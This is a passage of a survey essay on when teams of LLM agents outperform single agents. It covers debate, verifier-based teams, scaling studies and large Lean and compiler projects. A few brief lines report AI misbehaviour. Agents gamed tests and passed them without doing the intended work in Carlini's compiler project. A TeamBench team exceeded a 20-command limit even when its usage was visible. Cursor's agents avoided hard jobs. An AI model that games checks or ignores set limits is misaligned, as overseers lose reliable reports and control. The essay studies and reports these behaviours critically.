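*DIANOIA* describes a system in which three agents with different instructions each propose an answer. A program or model checks the answers, and a reviewer explains what went wrong. Another agent then combines and repairs the answers, with up to three rounds of checking. A simpler method, "best of three", takes three answers from one model and uses the same check to choose between them.

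| Test | Kind of check | One agent | Best of three | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (MBPP) | Complete | 76.0% | 78.4% | 84.6% |
| Function calls (BFCL-SP) | Complete | 81.8% | 84.0% | 92.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Partial | 83.6% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | Partial | 70.0% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Long interactive tasks (VitaBench) | Partial | 29.5% | Not tested | 45.0% |

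*DIANOIA* argues that complete checks bring the largest gains. Its team scored 6.6 points higher than the strongest rival multi-agent method on short programs and 3.5 points higher on function calls, but only 1.3 points higher on school mathematics. The pattern mostly disappears when the team is compared with a single agent, because the two largest gains then came on AIME and VitaBench, which have only partial checks. AIME is a very small test, and the VitaBench run used a much larger model, so neither result is directly comparable with the rest. Both are still evidence against the idea that teams need a complete check to be useful.

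The system's accuracy in recognising right answers is better evidence for complete checks. Reviewers misjudged 5.8% of answers when they could see the results of running the code, but 17.5% of school mathematics answers, where they relied on a model's verdict. The difference is clearer with a newer model. Best of three raised its score on short programs from 78.4% to 83.2%, but its school mathematics score went from 84.2% to 83.8%.

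The partial check for school mathematics accepted answers that were right 94.0% of the time, but most of the answers it saw were right to begin with. It accepted 86.6% of the right answers, so if about 84% of the answers it saw were right, it also accepted roughly 28% of the wrong ones. On problems where only 5% of attempts are right, about 14% of the answers accepted by a check with these error rates would be right.

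A check can also show an agent how to fix an answer. Of the short programming problems the team solved, it solved 16.4% by selecting a proposal without changing it and 78.1% by selecting one and repairing it. In the other 5.5%, every original proposal had failed, and the final agent wrote a working program with the help of the reviewer's hints. An error message that shows the failing input is far more useful for repairing code than another agent's opinion that the code looks wrong.

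*DIANOIA* has no results for tasks without an external check. It also treats any answer that passes the tests as correct, although tests can miss bugs and agents can game them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik make a similar assumption in their theory of agent networks, where an answer counts as correct if it meets the checker's own standard. This assumption is reasonable for a proof checker, but much less so for a handful of software tests.

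### Debate without an external check

In a debate, agents read each other's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. A fair test compares debate with other methods that use the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debate with 23 small models and found that it beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 6.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both advantages disappeared when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent answers, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that agents did better revising their answers alone than debating. On a hard subset of MMLU, copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% alone and 60.7% in debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling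 out.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. It tested the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, with up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0%. A "mixture of agents", in which each layer of agents combines the previous layer's answers, scored 71.4%. Debate beat voting by only 13 questions, and these scores were the best of many configurations, so its lead may be luck. The mixture's lead of 27 questions over voting is less likely to be luck.

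Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They show that debate's gain over an initial vote is exactly

$$G = HR + MI - VL.$$

H is the share of questions on which some agent is right but the vote is wrong, and R is how often debate corrects the vote on those questions. M is the share on which no agent is right at first, and I is how often debate still produces the right answer. V is the share on which the vote is already right, and L is how often debate changes it to a wrong answer. Debate therefore helps when agents disagree in useful ways and can tell good reasoning from bad.

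Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that models can do the second part. They paired right arguments with wrong ones of similar length and removed the stated answers from both. On average, models favoured the right answer more after reading the right argument, in all four combinations of model and test. In another experiment, they chose the final answer by the same method before and after debate. Average accuracy rose from 76.45% before any discussion to 78.52% after three rounds, so the exchange itself added about two points.

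Agents also discard right answers when they debate. In one test of 300 questions, the initial vote was right on 72.3%, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds of debate, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions with at least one right answer had fallen to the same figure because so few agents still disagreed. A team with a mechanical check should probably run it on the agents' original answers, before they debate. On contest mathematics, one model did worse with debate than with a simple vote, even though some of its agents had found right answers that the vote missed. Teams that mix models may be better at keeping or recovering such answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, they overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams.

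All of these tests have known answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had agents debate 50 political and social questions that have no correct answer. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the agents expressed, but their final choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Qian didn't measure whether the reasoning improved, but the result suggests that a lively argument between agents is poor evidence that any of them has reconsidered.

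Discussion also can't supply a fact that none of the agents has. Heng (2026) proves this in *Global Coherence* for agents that exchange messages without making new observations, and tests it on 40 tasks about changes to a shared setting. A model solved all 40 when it could see the latest change. When that change was hidden, longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes each scored between 12 and 17, close to the one in three expected from guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

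A mechanical check can supply such a fact, because running the code produces a new observation. But agents may not act on what they learn. Heng also ran a TeamBench task that limited the whole team to 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four out of five when the agents could see how many commands the team had used. When a program refused the twenty-first command, the team stayed within the limit every time.

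## On which tasks does a team beat a single agent?

A test suite or proof checker helps a single agent too, so a team that does well with one may not have needed to be a team. Finding out takes a single-agent baseline on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues provide baselines for six benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. (They work at Google and MIT, and are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who built TeamBench.)

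### Six benchmarks and five layouts

The study compares a single agent with independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams. Each team has three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid layouts. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Kim and colleagues summarised the study in January 2026, it covered 180 configurations (nine models in five layouts on four benchmarks). They have since added two benchmarks with eight models each, for a total of 260 configurations.

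Kim and colleagues aimed to give every layout the same prompts, tools and budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The table shows success rates averaged across models, with the relative change from the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Typical task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer an analyst's question about a company | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralized (+80.8%) | About 55%, independent (+57%) |
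| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralized (+9.2%) | About 21%, independent (-35%) |
| Workbench | Do office jobs such as sending email | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralized (+5.6%) | About 56%, independent (-11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Administer a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+1.7%) | 27.8%, centralized (-19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported software bug | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (-2.1%) | 44.4%, independent (-14.9%) |
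| PlanCraft | Craft an item in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (-39.1%) | 17.0%, independent (-70.0%) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and layouts, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. This average is nearly useless for deciding whether to use a team, because individual results range from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

### A Minecraft wall and a company's finances

Kim and colleagues looked at the agents' logs to explain the two extremes. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent took three turns:

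1. It looked up the recipe, which is six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three grid.
2. It moved the diorite into the grid.
3. It crafted the wall.

A centralized team split this job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup. Another checked the inventory, which all the agents could already see. The third crafted the wall, which was the only part that needed doing. The team used much of its budget on messages.

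In the finance example, a single agent began with a web search for merger news and got superficial results. It then searched the US regulator's database of company filings in little depth, and spent turns three to seven following one lead after another without covering enough ground. In the centralized team, three agents could work without waiting for one another. One covered regulation and news, another researched the filings, and the third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator combined their findings.

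Decomposability fits the results at the two extremes, finance and crafting, much better than narrow scope, determinism and mechanical checks do. If those three properties made teams work, teams should have done better at crafting than at finance, but they did worse. Workbench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench also have mechanical checks, and on all three the best team roughly matched the single agent.

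Single agents were already fairly good at crafting, which left teams less room to improve, but that can't explain why a team loses more than a third of its successes. Single agents did even better on Workbench, and most teams roughly broke even there.

The evidence for decomposability is weaker than the size of these effects suggests. Kim and colleagues didn't measure it separately, so the case for it rests mostly on reading the logs. They gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1, based partly on how strictly its steps depend on each other and partly on how much teams lost on it, which makes the score somewhat circular. The score also hardly distinguishes crafting (0.419) from financial analysis (0.407). They estimate that teams start to lose at about 0.40, although financial analysis lies just above that.

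The crafting team was also badly managed. The result shows the harm in splitting work that doesn't divide well, but an orchestrator that could recognise a three-step job and give all of it to one agent would probably have avoided most of the loss.

### What a handoff costs

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a simple account of this cost. Suppose a task has k steps that must happen in order, and each costs $c_{\text{step}}$. A single agent pays $k \cdot c_{\text{step}}$. If a team hands the work over h times, and every handoff costs the same, it pays

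$$k \cdot c_{\text{step}} + h\,(c_{\text{comm}} + c_{\text{recon}}).$$

Here $c_{\text{comm}}$ is the number of tokens used to write and read the message, and $c_{\text{recon}}$ is the number used to work out what the message left out. Banu's example is a bug fix with three steps of 100 tokens each: interpreting a failing test, finding the cause and writing a patch. A single agent uses 300 tokens. A team of three uses 390, because each of its two handoffs adds 25 tokens for the message and 20 for the reconstruction. The extra 90 tokens bring no benefit unless one of the agents has a tool, skill or source of information that the others lack.

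A handoff can also lose information permanently. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, a summary can't contain more information about a result than the full record behind it, so a handoff can at best preserve that information.

A team can finish a task faster than a single agent if the task divides into independent parts. The agents work in parallel, so the team needs only the time of the longest part, plus the time to assign the work and combine the results. If a legal review, a security review and a cost estimate each take eight minutes, and coordination takes two, a team finishes in ten minutes and a single agent in 24. Kim and colleagues found that teams working on finance tasks also gave better answers, which the time saved doesn't explain. The agents must have examined material that a single agent didn't reach within its budget.

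Banu compares the theory only with Kim and colleagues' earlier figures, so the good fit isn't independent evidence. The arithmetic also assumes that a single agent can carry its whole history without getting worse, which is doubtful on long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tested this on a ledger that agents had to reconcile step by step, where some steps depended on much earlier ones. It measured how single agents fared as the task went on and how much a handoff hurt performance, and used both to predict when a team whose agents did five steps each would start to beat a single agent. The team won at all three lengths tested, as predicted. This was one task with one model, but it shows that a team can win even when every step depends on the one before.

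Dividing the work helped with the ledger and the Towers of Hanoi, even though both are sequential, like crafting. Whether a sequential task suits a team probably depends on its length and on how much information each agent must pass to the next. A three-turn crafting recipe leaves a single agent little history to lose track of, so a fresh agent has no advantage. In Hanoi, a short message can hold everything the next agent needs.

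### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model, the task and the layout. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

where z is how far the single agent's score lies above the average, in standard deviations. This is zero at z = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt. The idea is that a team has less to gain when a single agent already does well, but still has to pay for coordination.

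In some individual results, the effect of using a team differed sharply between models. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of tasks alone and 35% in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 50% in the same kind of team.

An older study points the same way. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, reran several team designs with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared the results with those their inventors had published for ChatGPT:

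| Test | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT team | Gemini alone | Gemini team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 67.0% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 52.2% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77% | 85% | 93.8% | 94.6% |

These gains shrank by more than the 100% ceiling on scores would explain. On HumanEval, the team eliminated 63% of the single agent's failures with ChatGPT but 31% with Gemini. On MBPP, the share fell from 33% to 6%. Gao and colleagues also found that teams used 4 to 220 times as many input tokens on most of their datasets, which is a large increase for one more correct program in a hundred.

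The 45% figure is much less certain than the general pattern. The 0.040 in the formula has a 95% confidence interval from -0.074 to 0.155. Because of that uncertainty alone, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

A more serious problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value for the interaction behind the threshold rises from 0.004 to 0.105, so it is no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score remains a significant predictor on its own, but its coefficient is positive, which only means that teams also tend to do well on tasks where single agents do well. It doesn't confirm that teams stop helping once single agents are good enough, as Kim and colleagues claim.

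Kim and colleagues also report that 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench fit the threshold. Their published scores match that figure if one compares the single agent with the best of the four teams. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best of four teams will often beat a single agent by luck, particularly if the single agent had a bad run. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results where the single agent scored 45% or higher, because it beat all four teams in six of those seven cases.

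A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. On web browsing, single agents averaged 31.8%, well below the threshold, but the best team layout gained only three points and independent teams lost about eleven.

### Coordination and tools

Teams took more turns than a single agent in every layout. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. On the original four benchmarks, the extra turns did not raise centralized teams' average success rate, which was 46.3%, compared with 46.6% for single agents.

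Kim and colleagues argue that this overhead does the most harm on tasks with many tools. If several agents share a fixed budget, each may have too little left to work out which of 16 tools to use and how. Banu describes a further difficulty when each agent has only some of the tools. An agent that lacks a tool must find out which agent has it, explain the problem and interpret the answer without having seen the work behind it. With 18 tools split evenly between three agents, each agent depends on the other two for 12 of them. A shared directory of tools would make the search much easier, but the agent would still have to explain the problem and interpret the answer.

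The data barely support this explanation, though it is plausible. Workbench has 16 tools and the other benchmarks have between two and seven, so the effect of having many tools can't be separated from the effects of Workbench's other features. Decentralized teams also did slightly better than single agents on Workbench.

Another problem is that the statistical evidence rests on an interaction that, if anything, favours teams. The interaction is between the number of tools and efficiency, which is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. It is negative, so efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, and single agents are by far the most efficient layout. The interaction is also no longer significant when Kim and colleagues account for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.205). A more direct term, the number of tools multiplied by the extra turns a team takes, has the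 expected sign but could easily be chance (p = 0.211).

### How far to trust the study

Kim and colleagues' full equation has 20 parameters and a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores left out of the fitting. A four-parameter version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The detailed measurements of how teams coordinate therefore improve the predictions very little.

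Kim and colleagues report that the equation correctly predicts the best layout for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for random guessing. However, these configurations come from the same benchmarks as the ones used for fitting. When Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web browsing, the equation wrongly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for each model. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, below the predicted 56%.

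In that test, the best team layout raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. This is some evidence that teams can still help newer models, at least on tasks where a single agent fails more than half the time.

The budgets may not have been equal in practice. The published success rates per 1,000 tokens imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. A single agent could also take only ten rounds of action, while the three workers in a centralized team could take up to 45 between them. The crafting result therefore looks even worse for teams, since they lost despite having more resources. The finance result is harder to interpret, because a single agent with three times the budget might have closed some of the gap.

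In Kim and colleagues' study, teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also estimates that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but these figures come from an analysis of tokens in the agents' logs and describe extra work caused by coordination failures rather than failed tasks.

The study also doesn't measure reliability in the sense of repeated success by the same team. It reports that scores varied least on Workbench and most on web browsing, but each figure for variation combines 45 runs with different models and layouts. These figures show how much the choice of model and layout matters, not whether a given team gets steadier results on deterministic tasks.

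None of the six benchmarks includes work that people would judge on taste or originality, and Kim and colleagues left out measures such as creativity because these need human judgement. The study can therefore show that a narrow task doesn't guarantee that a team will succeed, but it provides little evidence on whether teams fail at open-ended work.

### One narrow task, divided four ways

Comparing crafting with financial analysis changes many things at once. The VAT experiment by Santos keeps the task, model, tools and checks fixed and changes only how many agents share the five decisions. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the orchestrator was an ordinary program that made no model calls. Santos also tested a single agent without an orchestrator:

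| Arrangement | Correct | Tokens per case | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no orchestrator | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One agent under an orchestrator | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two agents | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three agents | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five agents | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

In the team of two, one agent classified the goods and found the country whose tax applied, and the other made the remaining three decisions. In the team of three, separate agents classified the goods and found the country, which did not change accuracy.

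The two best teams beat the single agent by 7.5 percentage points, but they also used more tokens. Santos therefore gave the single agent longer instructions, worked examples and space for notes, which brought its token use to within 10% of the two-agent team's. It then scored 76.5%, 6.5 points behind that team. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.5 points behind to 2.5 ahead, so the team's lead could be due to chance. None of the four main comparisons Santos chose in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests.

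The pattern of mistakes fits the handoff argument better than the overall scores do. With five agents, 39 of 46 failures began at the final decision, where one agent had to interpret records written by the other four. On sales between businesses in different countries, the three-agent team got 92% right and the five-agent team got 62%, though there were only ten such cases.

A bug in Santos's first version shows how handoffs can go wrong. The agent that calculated the tax received the invoice amounts only if an earlier agent happened to repeat them. The two-agent team failed every case that needed those amounts until Santos fixed the bug and reran the main experiment. A single agent given the whole invoice wouldn't have this problem.

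The best score in the experiment came from restarting the job, not from dividing the work. When Santos made one call in each case time out, most arrangements recovered and scored about the same as before. But the single agent under an orchestrator restarted the whole job, and the automatic checks rejected some of the bad attempts. Its score rose from 72.0% to 88.0%, using nearly three times as many tokens as usual. This was an unplanned finding in a small study, but it suggests that a firm with money for extra agents should first try spending it on extra attempts.

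Santos calls the experiment a pilot and estimates that a proper test would need about 90 cases instead of 40. The program that generated the cases also supplied the correct answers. A stronger model might get nearly everything right alone, and then dividing the work would hardly matter. Even so, this task is about as narrow and rule-bound as office work gets, and the experiment found no clear advantage for a team.

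### Newer models and larger budgets

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) later tested part of Kim and colleagues' argument on long, complex tasks. Extra agents tended to help when the parts of a task had few links between them, while a single agent often did better on tightly connected work. Performance peaked with a modest number of agents. These results support decomposability as the main explanation, and they come from longer tasks than crafting a wall.

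*PACE* (2026) discusses an experiment by Tran and Kiela on questions that require chaining several facts together, a fairly sequential task. With only 100 tokens for thinking, debating agents scored 7.7 points higher than a single agent, but that budget cut off the reasoning of both. The team scored 1.2 points lower than the single agent at 500 tokens, and 2.3 to 3.5 points lower between 1,000 and 10,000. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Tran and Kiela found that single agents matched or beat teams whatever the single agent's score, so the 45% threshold doesn't seem to apply to this kind of task.

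In customer service, the user can also act and change the situation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that earlier scaling studies left the user out, and concludes that anyone who proposes a team for such work should have to show that it helps.

The most favourable recent results for teams come from much larger teams. *Agensh* (2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents six hours on each of five demanding tasks and measured the share of tests that their work passed. One agent averaged 19.31%, eight agents 20.68%, 32 agents 26.52% and 128 agents 28.78%. On a task involving pandoc, a document converter, the score rose from 33.89% with one agent to 55.06% with 1,024. Kim and colleagues had concluded that once a team grows beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little budget left to reason well, but these results show that this limit isn't universal.

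However, *Agensh* gave every team the same amount of time, and 128 agents working for six hours can do up to 128 times as much computation as one. The comparison shows that a large team can get further by a deadline, which matters to many users, but it doesn't show that a team would do better than a single agent given the same total computation.

Kim and colleagues' token budgets were also tiny by current standards. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested agents with between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, or roughly 20 to 20,000 times the average in Kim and colleagues' study. Every system kept improving as its budget grew, but with diminishing returns. Past a certain point, which varied by system and task, extending one session helped less than starting separate sessions and keeping the best result. So there is a good case for using very large budgets to run several agents, even on work that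 can't be divided, provided there is a way to identify the best result.

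## Where have agent teams produced results that hold up?

Running many attempts helps when something can pick out the good ones, and proof checkers do this almost perfectly. Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code, has a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. An agent can fail at a proof a hundred times with no harm beyond the cost of running it. This is why some of the most impressive work by agent teams is in mathematics.

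### Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles first correctly proved in a 1995 publication, states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians have also been translating a proof into Lean, which they expected to take years. The agents' proof has about 13 million lines and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems.

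People wrote the one-line Lean statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics during the run. But the agents built on a lot of earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib (a large library of mathematics in Lean), and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects.

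The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe. It works as follows:

1. An agent posts the statement of a theorem without a proof. Nobody can edit the statement afterwards.
2. Any agent can try to prove it, and the proof can assume other posted statements, including unproved ones.
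3. Lean checks that the theorem follows from those assumptions. Each unproved assumption is then a separate job for any agent that wants it.
4. Once every assumption has a proof, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

This lets a team split up a long chain of reasoning. An agent can use a lemma before anyone has proved it, because other proofs rely only on its statement. Whether work can be split up therefore depends on the team's tools as well as the task. Some work, such as writing a novel, can't be split up this way. The later chapters depend on how the author wrote the earlier ones, so a list of what happens in each chapter isn't enough to write them separately.

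The agents also reviewed each other's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them. Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement, but agents can waste days trying to prove one. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof. Even reviewers as lenient as the verifiers in TeamBench could be useful in a project like this, because a mistake they missed would delay the work without making the final theorem wrong.

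The platform checks each proof separately, so Anthropic rebuilt all the proofs as a single Lean project, which passed checks by two outside programs.

The proof isn't well organised, and Lean doesn't check for that. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic upgraded Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed, and most of those needed individual repairs. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the main human project to formalise the theorem, nevertheless considers such machine-written proofs robust enough to build on.

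### Did it take a team?

Anthropic didn't report a single-agent baseline, and smaller projects suggest that a large team is often unnecessary. Chen and colleagues list four that people completed on Prove2Me in the summer of 2026, alongside an earlier project by a centrally managed swarm:

| Text translated into Lean | Agents | Days | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic combinatorics textbook (central swarm) | 30,000 | 7 | 130,000 |
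| *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook | 6 | 13 | 151,000 |
| Paper on exact matrix completion | 9 | 16 | 81,000 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 3 | 8 | 55,000 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization*, a textbook | 4 | 7 | 17,000 |

The small teams used newer models than the swarm did, and the texts differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the models. They also mention a project by Josef Urban in which a single coding agent wrote about 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks.

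At that pace, one agent would need nearly four years to write 13 million lines. The comparison is crude because newer models are faster and much of the Fermat proof is duplicated. But it suggests that the team mainly saved time, which fits the earlier evidence on tasks that divide into independent parts.

### New theorems

The Fermat agents had an existing proof to follow. When agents look for a new proof, nobody knows in advance whether a given approach will work.

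The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes agents that worked in groups and could message others in their group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. The proof came 88 hours after the first agents started, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours. The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

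People directed this search much more than they directed the Fermat project. They gave different groups different versions of the problem, two that required a proof that flows stay smooth and two that required a proof that they can break down. Nearly 100 other agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. This convinced the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the solution to the related problem. They also encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding agent to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. Partway through, they switched to a better version of the model.

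The 10,000 agents did not get from the problem to a proof on their own. The interventions were all sensible, but one run can't show how much each one helped.

A smaller team worked on the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt it. The model tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, Anthropic reports. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%. The subagents may not explain the difference between the two sessions, because the model was also making a second attempt.

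In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude after about six weeks of work. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who wrote "I guided us to the right situation" and credited Claude with most of the progress near the end. This is better described as a collaboration between a person and a model than as the work of an agent team.

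Two other major results may not have needed a team at all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held, roughly, that no algorithm can solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT much faster than trying every combination. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic's model found its faster algorithm with 14 million output tokens and no human input. This doesn't show whether one agent or several did the work, but it is about 9,000 times fewer tokens than the Navier–Stokes group used, so a famous result doesn't always require an enormous team.

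Anthropic's December solution to the invariant subspace problem leaves the same question open. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Anthropic credits an internal Claude model with the counterexample, and the company's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof, which passed three different checkers. Both results are strong evidence that current models can do original work when a program can check it, but neither can count as evidence for teams.

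### Checking that the theorem is the right one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem written in the file, but not that this is the theorem people wanted. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with machine-checked files. Novaknown reports that about 38 of these files, or 13%, didn't state the theorem claimed in the paper.

Some mismatches between a formal statement and the original are harmless. OpenAI's Lean file on the Exponential Time Hypothesis proves a slightly slower running time than the paper gives, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Other mismatches could leave a correct proof of a useless statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of the proved formal statements were faithful to the originals.

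Their remedy is to have people check a few statements very carefully. Before agents start work, a person must confirm the goal, its definitions and the main milestones one by one. So that people who can't read Lean can do this, an agent that hasn't seen the original informal statement translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original.

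Nobody has to read the thousands of intermediate theorems, because a badly chosen one can't change what the final statement means. The amount of human work depends on the length of the question, however long the agents' answer is. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the question fits on one line. In most office work, though, the conditions for a good answer could easily take longer to write down than the answer itself.

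### Rebuilding software that already exists

Programmers can check agents' work fairly strictly when the agents are copying a program that already works. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described such a project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines, at a cost of roughly $20,000. It could compile Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites.

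The team had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a job by putting a file in a shared folder, so the others would choose something else. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. It broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is effectively one giant test. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

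Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A script compiled most of Linux with GCC and the remaining files, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different selections. As with Prove2Me, a person found a way to divide a task that had looked indivisible, and the agents could then make progress in parallel.

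Besides asking for a compiler, Carlini wrote the software that kept the agents running, chose the tests and improved them whenever the agents found a way to pass without doing what was wanted. The finished compiler couldn't replace GCC. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Near the end of the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Passing 99% of the tests after two weeks' work is remarkable, but few programmers would trust a compiler with that failure rate.

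Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, described a larger experiment a month earlier in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The company ran hundreds of agents on single projects, including a web browser. When all the agents had equal status and claimed jobs by locking them, 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three, because most of them were waiting. The agents also avoided difficult jobs. Cursor got better results by having some agents plan, others carry out the plans, and another decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

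The browser agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor reported those figures but no score on the public tests for browsers. Developers who downloaded the first published version found that it didn't compile, and Cursor had to repair it. The experiment showed that hundreds of agents can keep working on one codebase for days. It gives much weaker evidence than Carlini's that the resulting software works, even though browsers also have detailed specifications and large public test suites.

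In 2026, hobbyists applied the same idea to commercial games, using agents to rebuild lost or unpublished source code. They can compile the new code and compare the result with the original program. This check works as well for one agent as for many, so the rebuilt games aren't evidence for teams in particular.

### Simulations and business rules

In computational chemistry, running a calculation is often easier than knowing whether it was the right one. *El Agente* (Zou, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that plans quantum-chemistry calculations, prepares the input files, runs the software and tries to repair failures. The team's average success rate on six university-level exercises was above 87%.

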